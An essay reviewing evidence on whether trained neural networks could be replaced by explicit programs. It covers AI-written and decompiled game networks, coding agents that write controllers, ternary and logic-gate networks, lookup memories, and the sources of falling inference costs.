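Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's original Breakout network are nonzero, and the network uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of those units track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer then moves the paddle towards that column, regardless of the bricks.

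Many of the weights are very large, up to 1,000, which makes the units act like yes-or-no tests. For example, if a unit's output levels off at 1 and −1, and the unit multiplies the distance between the paddle and the landing point by 1,000, even a one-column gap pushes the output to one of those limits. The unit then works like a line of code that checks whether the ball will land to the left of the paddle.

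Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, to separately turn the network back into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Each finished within about six minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and over 1,000 games they had the same average score, 502.9. The two models also decompiled weaker networks made by other models, including one that scored 1, and their programs reproduced those networks' mistakes.

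Every model scored higher when the team asked it for a Python program than when the team asked for network weights. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580 and networks that scored about 31. Astra's networks scored between half and two thirds as much as its programs. The sprint was small, with one to five runs for most results and only one for each Python program, but a larger study also found that programs scored higher than networks.

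Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, tested nine language models on 20 families of unpublished puzzle-like games. The models read each game's source code with half the levels removed, then produced a player for the missing levels. The four strongest models could revise their work after seeing how it failed. Their Python programs solved 97% to 100% of the attempts at missing levels. When the same models instead set the weights of a fixed network with 57,289 parameters, the networks solved 33% to 56%. The written weights solved 89% on the easy games, 27% on the hard ones and none on the single very hard one, while the programs stayed above 95% at every difficulty.

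When Lehmann let the models design their own networks, those four solved 68% to 90%. But 93% of the networks' weights were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. The networks computed "not" by subtracting from 1 and "and" by multiplying. They were also slower than the code, taking a median of 36 milliseconds per step on one processor thread, compared with 0.8 milliseconds for a Python player.

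Much of the programs' lead seems to come from search. A Python player could simulate the game and look for a winning sequence of moves, as Stockfish does. Players of this kind written in a single attempt solved 85% to 97%. When Lehmann told the models not to simulate or search, their single-attempt programs solved only 40%. Explicit code is very good at searching when the rules are known exactly, as they were in these games.

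### Handwritten digits

Recognising handwriting, unlike playing a game such as Breakout, doesn't suit a few simple rules, so Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that classifies images of handwritten digits, again in one reply. Astra had no access to the images. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units, like the game networks, and the team scored it on 10,000 test images from MNIST, a standard collection.

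| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | about 10% |
| Weights written by Astra, average of three | 50% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82% |
| Training the same network on 60,000 images | 97% |

Astra's networks detected strokes, bars, the insides of loops and ink in certain regions, then matched these against several imagined versions of each digit. They recognised 74% to 86% of the 0s and 1s but only 17% to 23% of the 9s. Networks that Astra wrote for digits turned on their side did equally well, so Astra wasn't copying a known network.

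The 82% method is also a short explicit algorithm. It consists of a few lines of code and ten average images of 784 pixels each, or 7,840 numbers in total. Unlike Astra's network, it was built from data. Astra had to work from a general idea of what a 9 looks like, whereas the averages record how thousands of people write one. The test therefore shows that a plan made without data falls well short on a fuzzy task, but not that code is worse than a network when both can use the data.

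In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), a language model writes small functions that measure something about an image, and a decision tree fitted to labelled examples combines them. The best versions were about as accurate as standard image networks on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing pictures. Both sets are easy, though, and according to the paper, older methods that work directly on the pixels also come close. Photographs of ordinary scenes would be a much harder test.

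### Written and trained networks

The decompilation of Astra's Breakout network is poor evidence that anyone could extract a program from a trained network. Astra had designed a plan and turned it into weights, so a source program existed, and the two models recovered it. The LessWrong commenter's comparison of weights to machine code therefore fits written networks much better than trained ones.

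Written networks have different weights from trained ones. In the written Breakout network, only 4% of the weights are nonzero, and their median size is 10. In a network trained with PPO for the same purpose, nearly all the weights are nonzero, with a median size of 0.08 and none above 9. Written networks are also extremely fragile. In Lehmann's tests, random changes a ten-millionth of the typical size of the weights cut the success rate of a group of written networks from 51% to 31%, mostly by disturbing weights that were meant to be exactly zero. Ordinary language models lose very little performance when engineers round their weights to 4 bits, which is a much larger change. When Lehmann tried to improve the written networks with PPO, their success rate had fallen to 4% by the first checkpoint.

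Networks with similar accuracy can also use different methods. Lehmann trained the fixed network on every level, including the ones normally held out, and it solved 90%. But it had learned to rely on particular colours, and it solved only 26% when Lehmann swapped them. With Astra's written weights, the same network solved as many levels after the swap as before. Anyone who studied only the written version would have misunderstood how the trained one works.

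Reading trained weights is harder too. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and showed the weights to Astra without letting it run code. Astra worked out where things were on the board. From one network it recovered the nine holes of a Whac-A-Mole game and named the game correctly, but it said incorrectly that the player hits a mole by stepping on it. The player has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action. The board layout is mostly visible in a heatmap of the first layer, and recovering it is still far from recovering the algorithm. This test isn't strictly comparable with the decompilation test, which let Astra analyse the weights with Python.

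Astra also edited 0.016% of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Kundu repeated this with Claude Opus 5.5 and raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1%, instead rescaling the final layer and changing how readily the model writes "Wait" or stops reasoning. The original model usually repeated itself until it ran out of space, and both edits helped it finish its answers. The model's mathematical ability was already in the trained weights, and neither edit turned any of it into code.

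### Programs that coding agents write and revise

A coding agent is a language model that can write files, run programs and look at the results. It can write a program to play a game or control a machine, then test the program and fix its failures. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, a 2026 paper about a contest between such programs, calls this "heuristic learning". The agent uses experience to change the program's code instead of changing a network's weights, as ordinary training does.

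In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, the engineer Jiayi Weng reports using an agent with an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026 to write rules for the full Atari version of Breakout. Successive versions scored 387, 507, 839 and 864, the highest score possible. For two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged "half-cheetah", the agent combined rules for a walking rhythm with planning a short way ahead. Both programs reached scores that trained networks commonly get. Another program played a first-person shooting game from the screen, using ordinary image processing and no trained network.

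Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, which used GPT-6 Astra and could read each task's source code, wrote programs that beat networks trained by standard trial-and-error methods on 15 of 16 tasks it could practise. In a maze with a locked door, the agent needed about 1,800 practice steps to reach the target, while DreamerV3, a network that learns to predict its surroundings, needed 400,000. The programs' rules are easy to read. In a StarCraft battle, for example, a long-range unit retreats if the nearest enemy swordsman is within 2.8 units of distance, and attacks otherwise. For a moment after each shot, it keeps a distance of 5.7.

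The agent did almost as well without the source code, keeping a perfect record in the mazes and winning 91.5% of the StarCraft battles, compared with 96.2% with the code. The programs were also brittle, since changing how much of the maze they could see cut their success rate from 100% to between 0% and 11%. One revision by the agent, without new practice, brought it back to nearly 100%.

The programs did worse when the agent couldn't practise and had only recordings of earlier attempts. The table gives average scores, where 0 is the score for random actions and 100 is an expert's score.

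| Task | Written program | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a point through a maze | 177 | 62 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through a maze | 72 | 63 |
| Kitchen jobs with a robot arm | 90 | 54 |
| Running, hopping and walking | 60 | 81 |
| Using a robot hand | 17 | 35 |

Programs beat networks on tasks that break into steps, such as finding a route or moving a kettle before opening a cupboard, but lost on tasks that depend on exact forces at many joints. Weng's walking programs suggest that code can handle some of these tasks too if the agent can test it and the program can plan ahead.

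The distinction between code and networks is unclear for one of the running programs. Given only 1% of the half-cheetah recordings, the agent wrote a controller that stores 10,000 recorded moments and calculates each action from those most similar to the current one. Zhang and colleagues count it as a written program, and it matched the average score of the recordings it came from. But most of its content is a table of numbers taken from data, so it is closer to Hasson and colleagues' "direct fit" than to a short algorithm.

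Programs also do well at playing games from raw screenshots. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared programs written by a larger model with a trained network of 2 billion weights on 170 tasks from 34 browser games. On average, the programs made 47.8% of the possible progress and the network made 30.9%. The programs' lead was biggest in puzzles (70.8% against 35.7%) and smallest in platform games (28.8% against 22.8%). The comparison favours the programs, because each program's score was the best of up to eight one-minute attempts, while the network's was an average over single games. On 31 of the tasks, the same large model was tested both writing programs and playing directly. Its programs scored 32.3% and its direct play 26.5%, a gap small enough to be chance.

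The program for the number puzzle 2048 typically needed about 5 milliseconds to read the board and choose a move, while the trained network took about 2.6 seconds to plan roughly three seconds of play. RicG's expectation that code will be faster is right on tasks like this, although some of the programs used ready-made vision software. Qiu and colleagues counted that software towards their time limit, but the agent didn't have to write it.

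Written programs also outscored networks in other studies, with similar qualifications. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Python programs averaged 0.87 on 16 one-player text games, while GPT-5.2 averaged 0.84. However, GPT-5.2 won more individual games, and the paper leaves out two-player games because writing a complete strategy against an opponent is much harder. In *Code to Control* (2026), programs beat networks trained with PPO on six Atari games, but the networks had only 100,000 training steps, and the programs received a list of on-screen objects instead of the picture.

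The most impressive programs play whole games of StarCraft II and Civilization. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had agents write these programs from an empty file, with access to the game. At StarCraft II's highest difficulty, where the computer opponent cheats, three programs written by GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 games out of 16. In Civilization, each of its three programs won all 16 games against one ordinary opponent. But the opponents were the scripts that come with the games, so the programs were playing other written programs, not networks. AlphaStar, a trained network from DeepMind, was already beating nearly all human players at StarCraft II in 2019, and nobody has tested these programs against an opponent that strong.

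### What AI programmers change

The failure of handwritten rules showed that people find programs for some tasks very hard to write. For games and control, AI programmers have made that failure weaker evidence that such programs can't be written. The rules for a two-legged robot's gait probably existed all along, but few people had the patience to find them by watching hundreds of falls. AI programmers are also improving quickly. On the second-hardest StarCraft II level that Huang and Xiao used, programs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 never won. Programs by its successor, Claude Fable 5, won 59% of their games. Astra wrote three programs, which won 12, 16 and 16 of the 16 games each played. A model's failure to write a program today is therefore poor evidence that nobody could write one.

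Testing matters as much as speed. In a fantasy adventure game that Huang and Xiao had never published, no model's programs won more than 27% of the time on average when written in one go. Letting the models play the game and revise their programs raised win rates by 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model. In each of these tasks, the agent can use a score to check whether a change helped. Cyc's editors had no comparable way to check whether a new rule about people and razors would cause trouble in some other story.

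The successes are therefore mostly in games. Someone wrote each of these games as a program, usually a fairly short one, so a good way of playing it may also be short. We would expect this if, as Cannell argues, the size of a model depends on the complexity of the world it predicts. Language and ordinary photographs don't come from a program that an agent can read or restart. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of small everyday tasks that are still hard to capture in clean rules, such as deciding which lines in a computer's log are important or ranking search results by what the user meant. People increasingly use language models for such tasks.

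None of these programs comes from a trained network's weights, either. A coding agent that beats a network at StarCraft has found another way to play and may have learned nothing about how the network does it. That is enough for someone who only wants faster code. It gives less support to the hope that an AI could rewrite itself, because the agent would have to write a program for everything it can do, including writing programs.

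The agents also draw on a great deal of prior knowledge. Astra could write a controller for a walking robot partly because it had learned from human text how engineers balance machines. Kundu found that every control network Claude Opus 5.5 wrote or repaired in that study followed a method from a textbook. The finished program can run without the language model because it needs only a tiny part of what the model learned, whereas a program that replaced the model would need nearly all of it.

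## Whether matrix multiplication itself can be replaced

Keeping a language model's learned numbers and changing only the arithmetic is less ambitious than replacing the model with a program. The LessWrong commenter who argued from piles of numbers concluded that a system for interpreting images or speech must be something like a giant matrix. This could mean only that the system must use many learned numbers at once, or also that it must multiply by them. Engineers have built networks that avoid much of the multiplication, so we can test whether it is necessary.

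### Weights of −1, 0 and 1

In a ternary network, every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Suppose a unit receives the inputs 2, 5 and 3. With ordinary weights of −0.9, 0.1 and 1.1, its weighted sum is

(−0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 5) + (1.1 × 3) = −1.8 + 0.5 + 3.3 = 2

If we round the weights to −1, 0 and 1, the sum becomes

−2 + 3 = 1

With weights of −1, 0 and 1, the computer subtracts the first input, skips the second and adds the third, so it doesn't multiply. In practice, a group of perhaps 128 weights shares a scale factor, so the computer does one multiplication per group.

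The rounded weights gave 1 instead of 2, so crude rounding would badly damage a finished network. One solution, described in *An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA--SSM Hybrid Language Model* (2026), is to round during training. The computer keeps a precise copy of every weight, rounds the copies each time it runs the network, and applies training adjustments to the precise copies. One small adjustment rarely changes a rounded weight, but many in the same direction eventually move it from 0 to 1. Training therefore still needs ordinary numbers, and only the finished network can run without them.

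Ternary weights don't remove the multiplication inside attention, because attention multiplies queries by keys, and the network computes both from the text. *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (2024) replaced attention with a memory that the model updates after each token. As *Reservoir Computing inspired Matrix Multiplication-free Language Model* (2025) explains, the update works on each number in the memory separately:

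new value = f × old value + (1 − f) × candidate

Ternary layers compute the candidate and the proportion f, which is between 0 and 1, from the current token. If the old value is 0.8, the candidate is 0.2 and f is 0.75, the new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. Updating 1,000 numbers this way takes 2,000 multiplications, whereas multiplying them by a square matrix would take a million. The drawback is that the memory has a fixed size, while attention can use every earlier token. The 2024 model performed about as well as leading transformers of the time, but its developers lacked the resources to test the design at 100 billion weights or more.

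Much larger ternary models now exist, mostly because engineers have learned to convert ordinary ones. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) examines 29 ternary language models. The largest it describes as trained from scratch has 8 billion weights, and the largest converted one, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, has 235 billion. A converted transformer keeps its attention mechanism, so it still multiplies queries by keys.

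The loss of quality can be small. PrismML released a ternary version of Qwen3.8 27B in September 2026. According to PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B*, it keeps 98.2% of the original's performance on standard tests and takes up 5.9 gigabytes. A model of this size normally takes up about 54 gigabytes. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* describes a November update that is better at coding and using tools and is no larger. Results for tiny models are less clear. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that at 60,000 weights, the conclusion depends on which ordinary network researchers choose for comparison.

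These models show that a capable network doesn't need finely graded weights. But each model still has billions of learned weights, each −1, 0 or 1, and these are no easier for a person to read than finely graded ones.

### Networks of logic gates

A logic gate takes bits as input and returns one bit. A gate with two inputs can return 0 or 1 for each of the four input combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11), so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. One of these is AND, which returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. In a differentiable logic gate network, training chooses which gate to use at each position.

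Training makes small changes, which bits don't allow, so during training the network uses numbers between 0 and 1. AND becomes a × b. Exclusive-or, which returns 1 when the bits differ, becomes a + b − 2ab, the formula that the Discrete Transformer learned for the same job. Each position starts as a weighted mixture of all 16 gates. Training adjusts the weights, and at the end each position keeps only the gate with the largest weight. To classify an image, the finished network runs the gates, counts how many return 1 in the group assigned to each class, and picks the class with the highest count.

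These networks are extremely fast but hard to train at scale. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that their accuracy is competitive, but that adding layers had tended to make them worse. To fix this, the researchers described each gate during training with four numbers, one for each input case, instead of 16. Training then needed 8.5 times fewer steps, and accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, stayed about the same or improved.

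Until recently, most tests of logic-gate networks involved no more than ten classes. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) extended them to 2,000. A language model, by comparison, may choose among 100,000 tokens at every step. Making logic-gate networks wider doesn't automatically help. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) reports that many of the extra groups of gates duplicate one another, so performance levels off. It proposes sending different inputs to different groups. As of October 2026, researchers were still working out how to make logic-gate networks benefit from size, as ordinary networks have for years.

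### Melting a network into logic

A commenter on 1a3orn's post about giant inscrutable matrices suggested rounding an ordinary network's weights to 3 bits and then converting the whole network into logic gates. The commenter complained that in present networks everything connects to everything, which makes it hard to verify that one activation has no effect on another. The commenter wasn't confident that the logic would be easier to read overall, only that it would be difficult in a different way.

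The conversion is possible because the processors that run networks consist of logic gates. For a very small unit, the result is also clearer than the weights. Suppose the weights are again −1, 0 and 1, the inputs a, b and c are bits, and the unit switches on when its weighted sum is above zero. The sum is c − a, so the unit is on only when c is 1 and a is 0. We can write this as "c and not a", which makes it obvious that b doesn't matter.

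With more inputs, the logic soon becomes harder to read than the weights. For example, one sentence can describe a unit that switches on when at least 51 of its 101 inputs are on, but a list of the smallest combinations that switch it on would have about 2 × 10²⁹ entries. A circuit that counts the active inputs would need only about 500 gates, but those gates would perform binary addition, and a reader would have to work out from them that the unit takes a majority vote.

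A large model would need a very large circuit if every nonzero weight had its own adder. PrismML's first ternary 27B model has about 19 billion nonzero weights, and adding one 8-bit number takes around 40 gates, so the layers alone would need roughly 760 billion gates. A real chip avoids this by reusing the same adders with different weights, which requires storing the weights in a table.

Logic would make some checks easier, because existing software can prove facts about circuits, such as that a particular wire never affects the output. That would answer part of the commenter's complaint, at least for small networks. But simpler weights don't necessarily make the algorithm easier to find, as the modular-addition transformers with only two or three weight values showed.

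### Looking up common phrases

Another way to avoid multiplication is to store results and look them up. In language, this makes sense for fixed phrases. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Diana, Princess of Wales". An ordinary model uses six layers of matrix multiplication to recognise this name. The vector at "Wales" represents a country in the early layers, then a royal title over the next few, and Diana herself by the sixth.

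Cheng and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, added a lookup memory called Engram. At each position, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters. A table with a row for every possible combination of three tokens would need about 10¹⁵ rows, which is far too many, so Engram uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any combination into a row number. Different phrases sometimes get the same row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for the pairs and eight for the triples and joins the 16 rows. Two phrases are very unlikely to share all their rows.

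The stored vector for a phrase is the same wherever the phrase appears, so it may not suit the context. The model therefore compares the vector with its current activations to calculate a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the vector by the gate before adding it. If the vector doesn't fit the context, the gate is close to 0 and the vector has little effect.

Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion weights each. Both used 3.8 billion weights per token and trained on the same text. In one, the team removed 17 of the 72 specialised blocks and spent the weights on a table of 5.7 billion numbers. That model did better on nearly all the tests:

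| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) | 37.8% | 40.8% |
| Competition-style mathematics (MATH) | 28.3% | 30.7% |

Surprisingly, the table helped more with reasoning puzzles than with trivia. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the early layers no longer have to assemble phrases, which leaves more layers for harder work. In support, they found that activations in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the other model.

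The table can't replace all of the computation, though. In smaller experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied how much of the weights that a model doesn't use on every token went to the table. Models did best when the table got 20% to 25% of these weights and less well when it got more, and they concluded that "memory cannot replace computation". Engram itself also multiplies each stored vector by learned matrices before using it.

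Turning the table off in the trained model cut its scores on factual tests to 29–44% of their original level, but cut its reading comprehension scores only to 81–93%. This fits Karpathy's idea of separating a store of facts from a core. But the model had never trained without the table, so some of the drop may come from the sudden change rather than from missing facts.

Engram has been used at very large scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion weights in Engram's lookup tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. The model differs from earlier DeepSeek models in many other ways, so its better performance doesn't show how much Engram contributes. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes a Qwen model that also uses Engram.

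Lookups take so little computation that the tables can be very large. The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows before the network needs them. Cheng and colleagues added a table of 100 billion weights to an 8-billion-weight model and kept the table in ordinary computer memory, outside the GPU. The model ran only 2.8% slower, but the table made its description more than ten times longer.

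A lookup is also close to matrix multiplication. Fetching the fifth row of a table gives the same result as multiplying the table by a list that has a 1 in fifth place and zeros everywhere else, except that the computer skips the zeros. Like ternary weights, a lookup saves arithmetic by avoiding trivial multiplications, but training still has to fill in the table.

### Why chips favour matrices

Even if multiplication isn't essential, nearly every large network still uses a lot of it, largely because it suits the hardware. Two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contain 2 million numbers, and multiplying them takes a billion multiplications. A chip can therefore use each number 1,000 times after fetching it from memory, which helps because fetching a number is usually much slower than multiplying it. The steps are also the same whatever the numbers are, so thousands of small circuits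 can work in parallel without waiting for one another. Code that branches benefits much less from such a chip.

Research on ternary models, whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, shows how strong this advantage is. A sum with n ordinary weights takes n multiplications and about n additions. With ternary weights, half of them zero, it takes only about n/2 additions or subtractions, a quarter as many operations. Georganas and colleagues cite a method that works this way, storing only the positions and signs of the nonzero weights. It can speed up the reading of a long prompt, but it beats a GPU's standard matrix routine only when 75% to 88% of the weights are zero. In the models they examined, the share was 30% to 52%. Skipping the zeros requires reading from scattered locations in memory, which can take longer than the multiplications it saves.

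Georganas and colleagues at Intel do the opposite. Their software stores ternary weights compactly, then converts them back to ordinary numbers and multiplies by them. Models generated text up to 1.27 times faster this way than with the best 2-bit storage, because the chip had less to read from memory. On one eight-core laptop processor, unpacking the weights took so long that the simpler 2-bit format was faster. So hardware that multiplies may still be the best choice for running a network that doesn't need to multiply by its weights.

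Researchers mostly have GPUs, so they develop and enlarge the designs that GPUs run well. Matrices would probably dominate even if another kind of arithmetic could work just as well, so their dominance is weak evidence that they are necessary. But this doesn't show that a better alternative exists. Reusing numbers and keeping circuits synchronized would be useful on almost any chip, and a processor designed for ternary weights would probably keep the grid of a matrix and leave out only the multipliers.

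The hardware argument also does little to support the case for a short program. It explains why multiplication is so common, but not why every successful substitute still has so many learned numbers. A million logic gates need 4 million bits to record which of the 16 types each gate is, plus more for the wiring. If general ability needs a large table of learned numbers, changing how a chip combines them won't make the table smaller.

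### Where the efficiency gains have come from

RicG expected that rewriting a network as code might make it dramatically cheaper to run. Running costs have fallen dramatically, but the cheaper systems are still networks. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost falls roughly 13-fold a year.

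Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes how Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and David Roodman made the estimate. They used five tests covering mathematics, science and games. For each score, they found the cheapest model at each date that could reach it. They counted all the tokens the model used, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it generates many tokens. On a test of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's o3 reached one score in early 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

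These are prices, so they don't directly measure how much computation a model needs. The cost of reaching a given score fell by 66% a quarter just after a model first reached it, but by 32% a quarter two years later. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* gives one possible reason: a company can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Developers may also train models specifically for well-known tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these effects. It estimates that the cost of a given score was falling 5- to 10-fold a year, and that better algorithms accounted for about a threefold fall a year after excluding the effects of hardware prices and competition. A threefold fall each year compounds to 27-fold in three years.

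Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* attributes part of the fall to quantisation and to distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Suppose a training text contains the words "she poured the tea into a cup". Ordinary training tells the student only that "cup" came next. The teacher might give "cup" a probability of 70%, "mug" 20% and "bowl" 10%, which also tells the student that the other two are reasonable. If pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's, training reduces

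loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Engineers can train a smaller student network to match a teacher network's probabilities, or train it on answers the teacher writes. A student with a tenth of the teacher's weights needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic for each token.

Distillation achieves some of the goals of extraction, since the student network behaves much like its teacher and takes far less computation. It is also good evidence that many large networks are bigger than they need to be to reach their test scores. But training only matches the student's outputs to the teacher's, so the student may use different internal steps, and distillation doesn't produce an explicit algorithm. Seth Herd guessed that for most kinds of thinking, distillation would do about as well as any method of compression, and so far nobody has produced extracted code that beats distillation on a general language model.

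A student that matches its teacher's score may still have lost abilities that the test doesn't measure. Recall of obscure facts is a likely example, because Li found that newer models were hardly better at it than older ones of the same size. In *how persistent is the inference cost burden*, Epoch AI also expects that a given ability will need a minimum number of weights, which would eventually slow the fall in cost.
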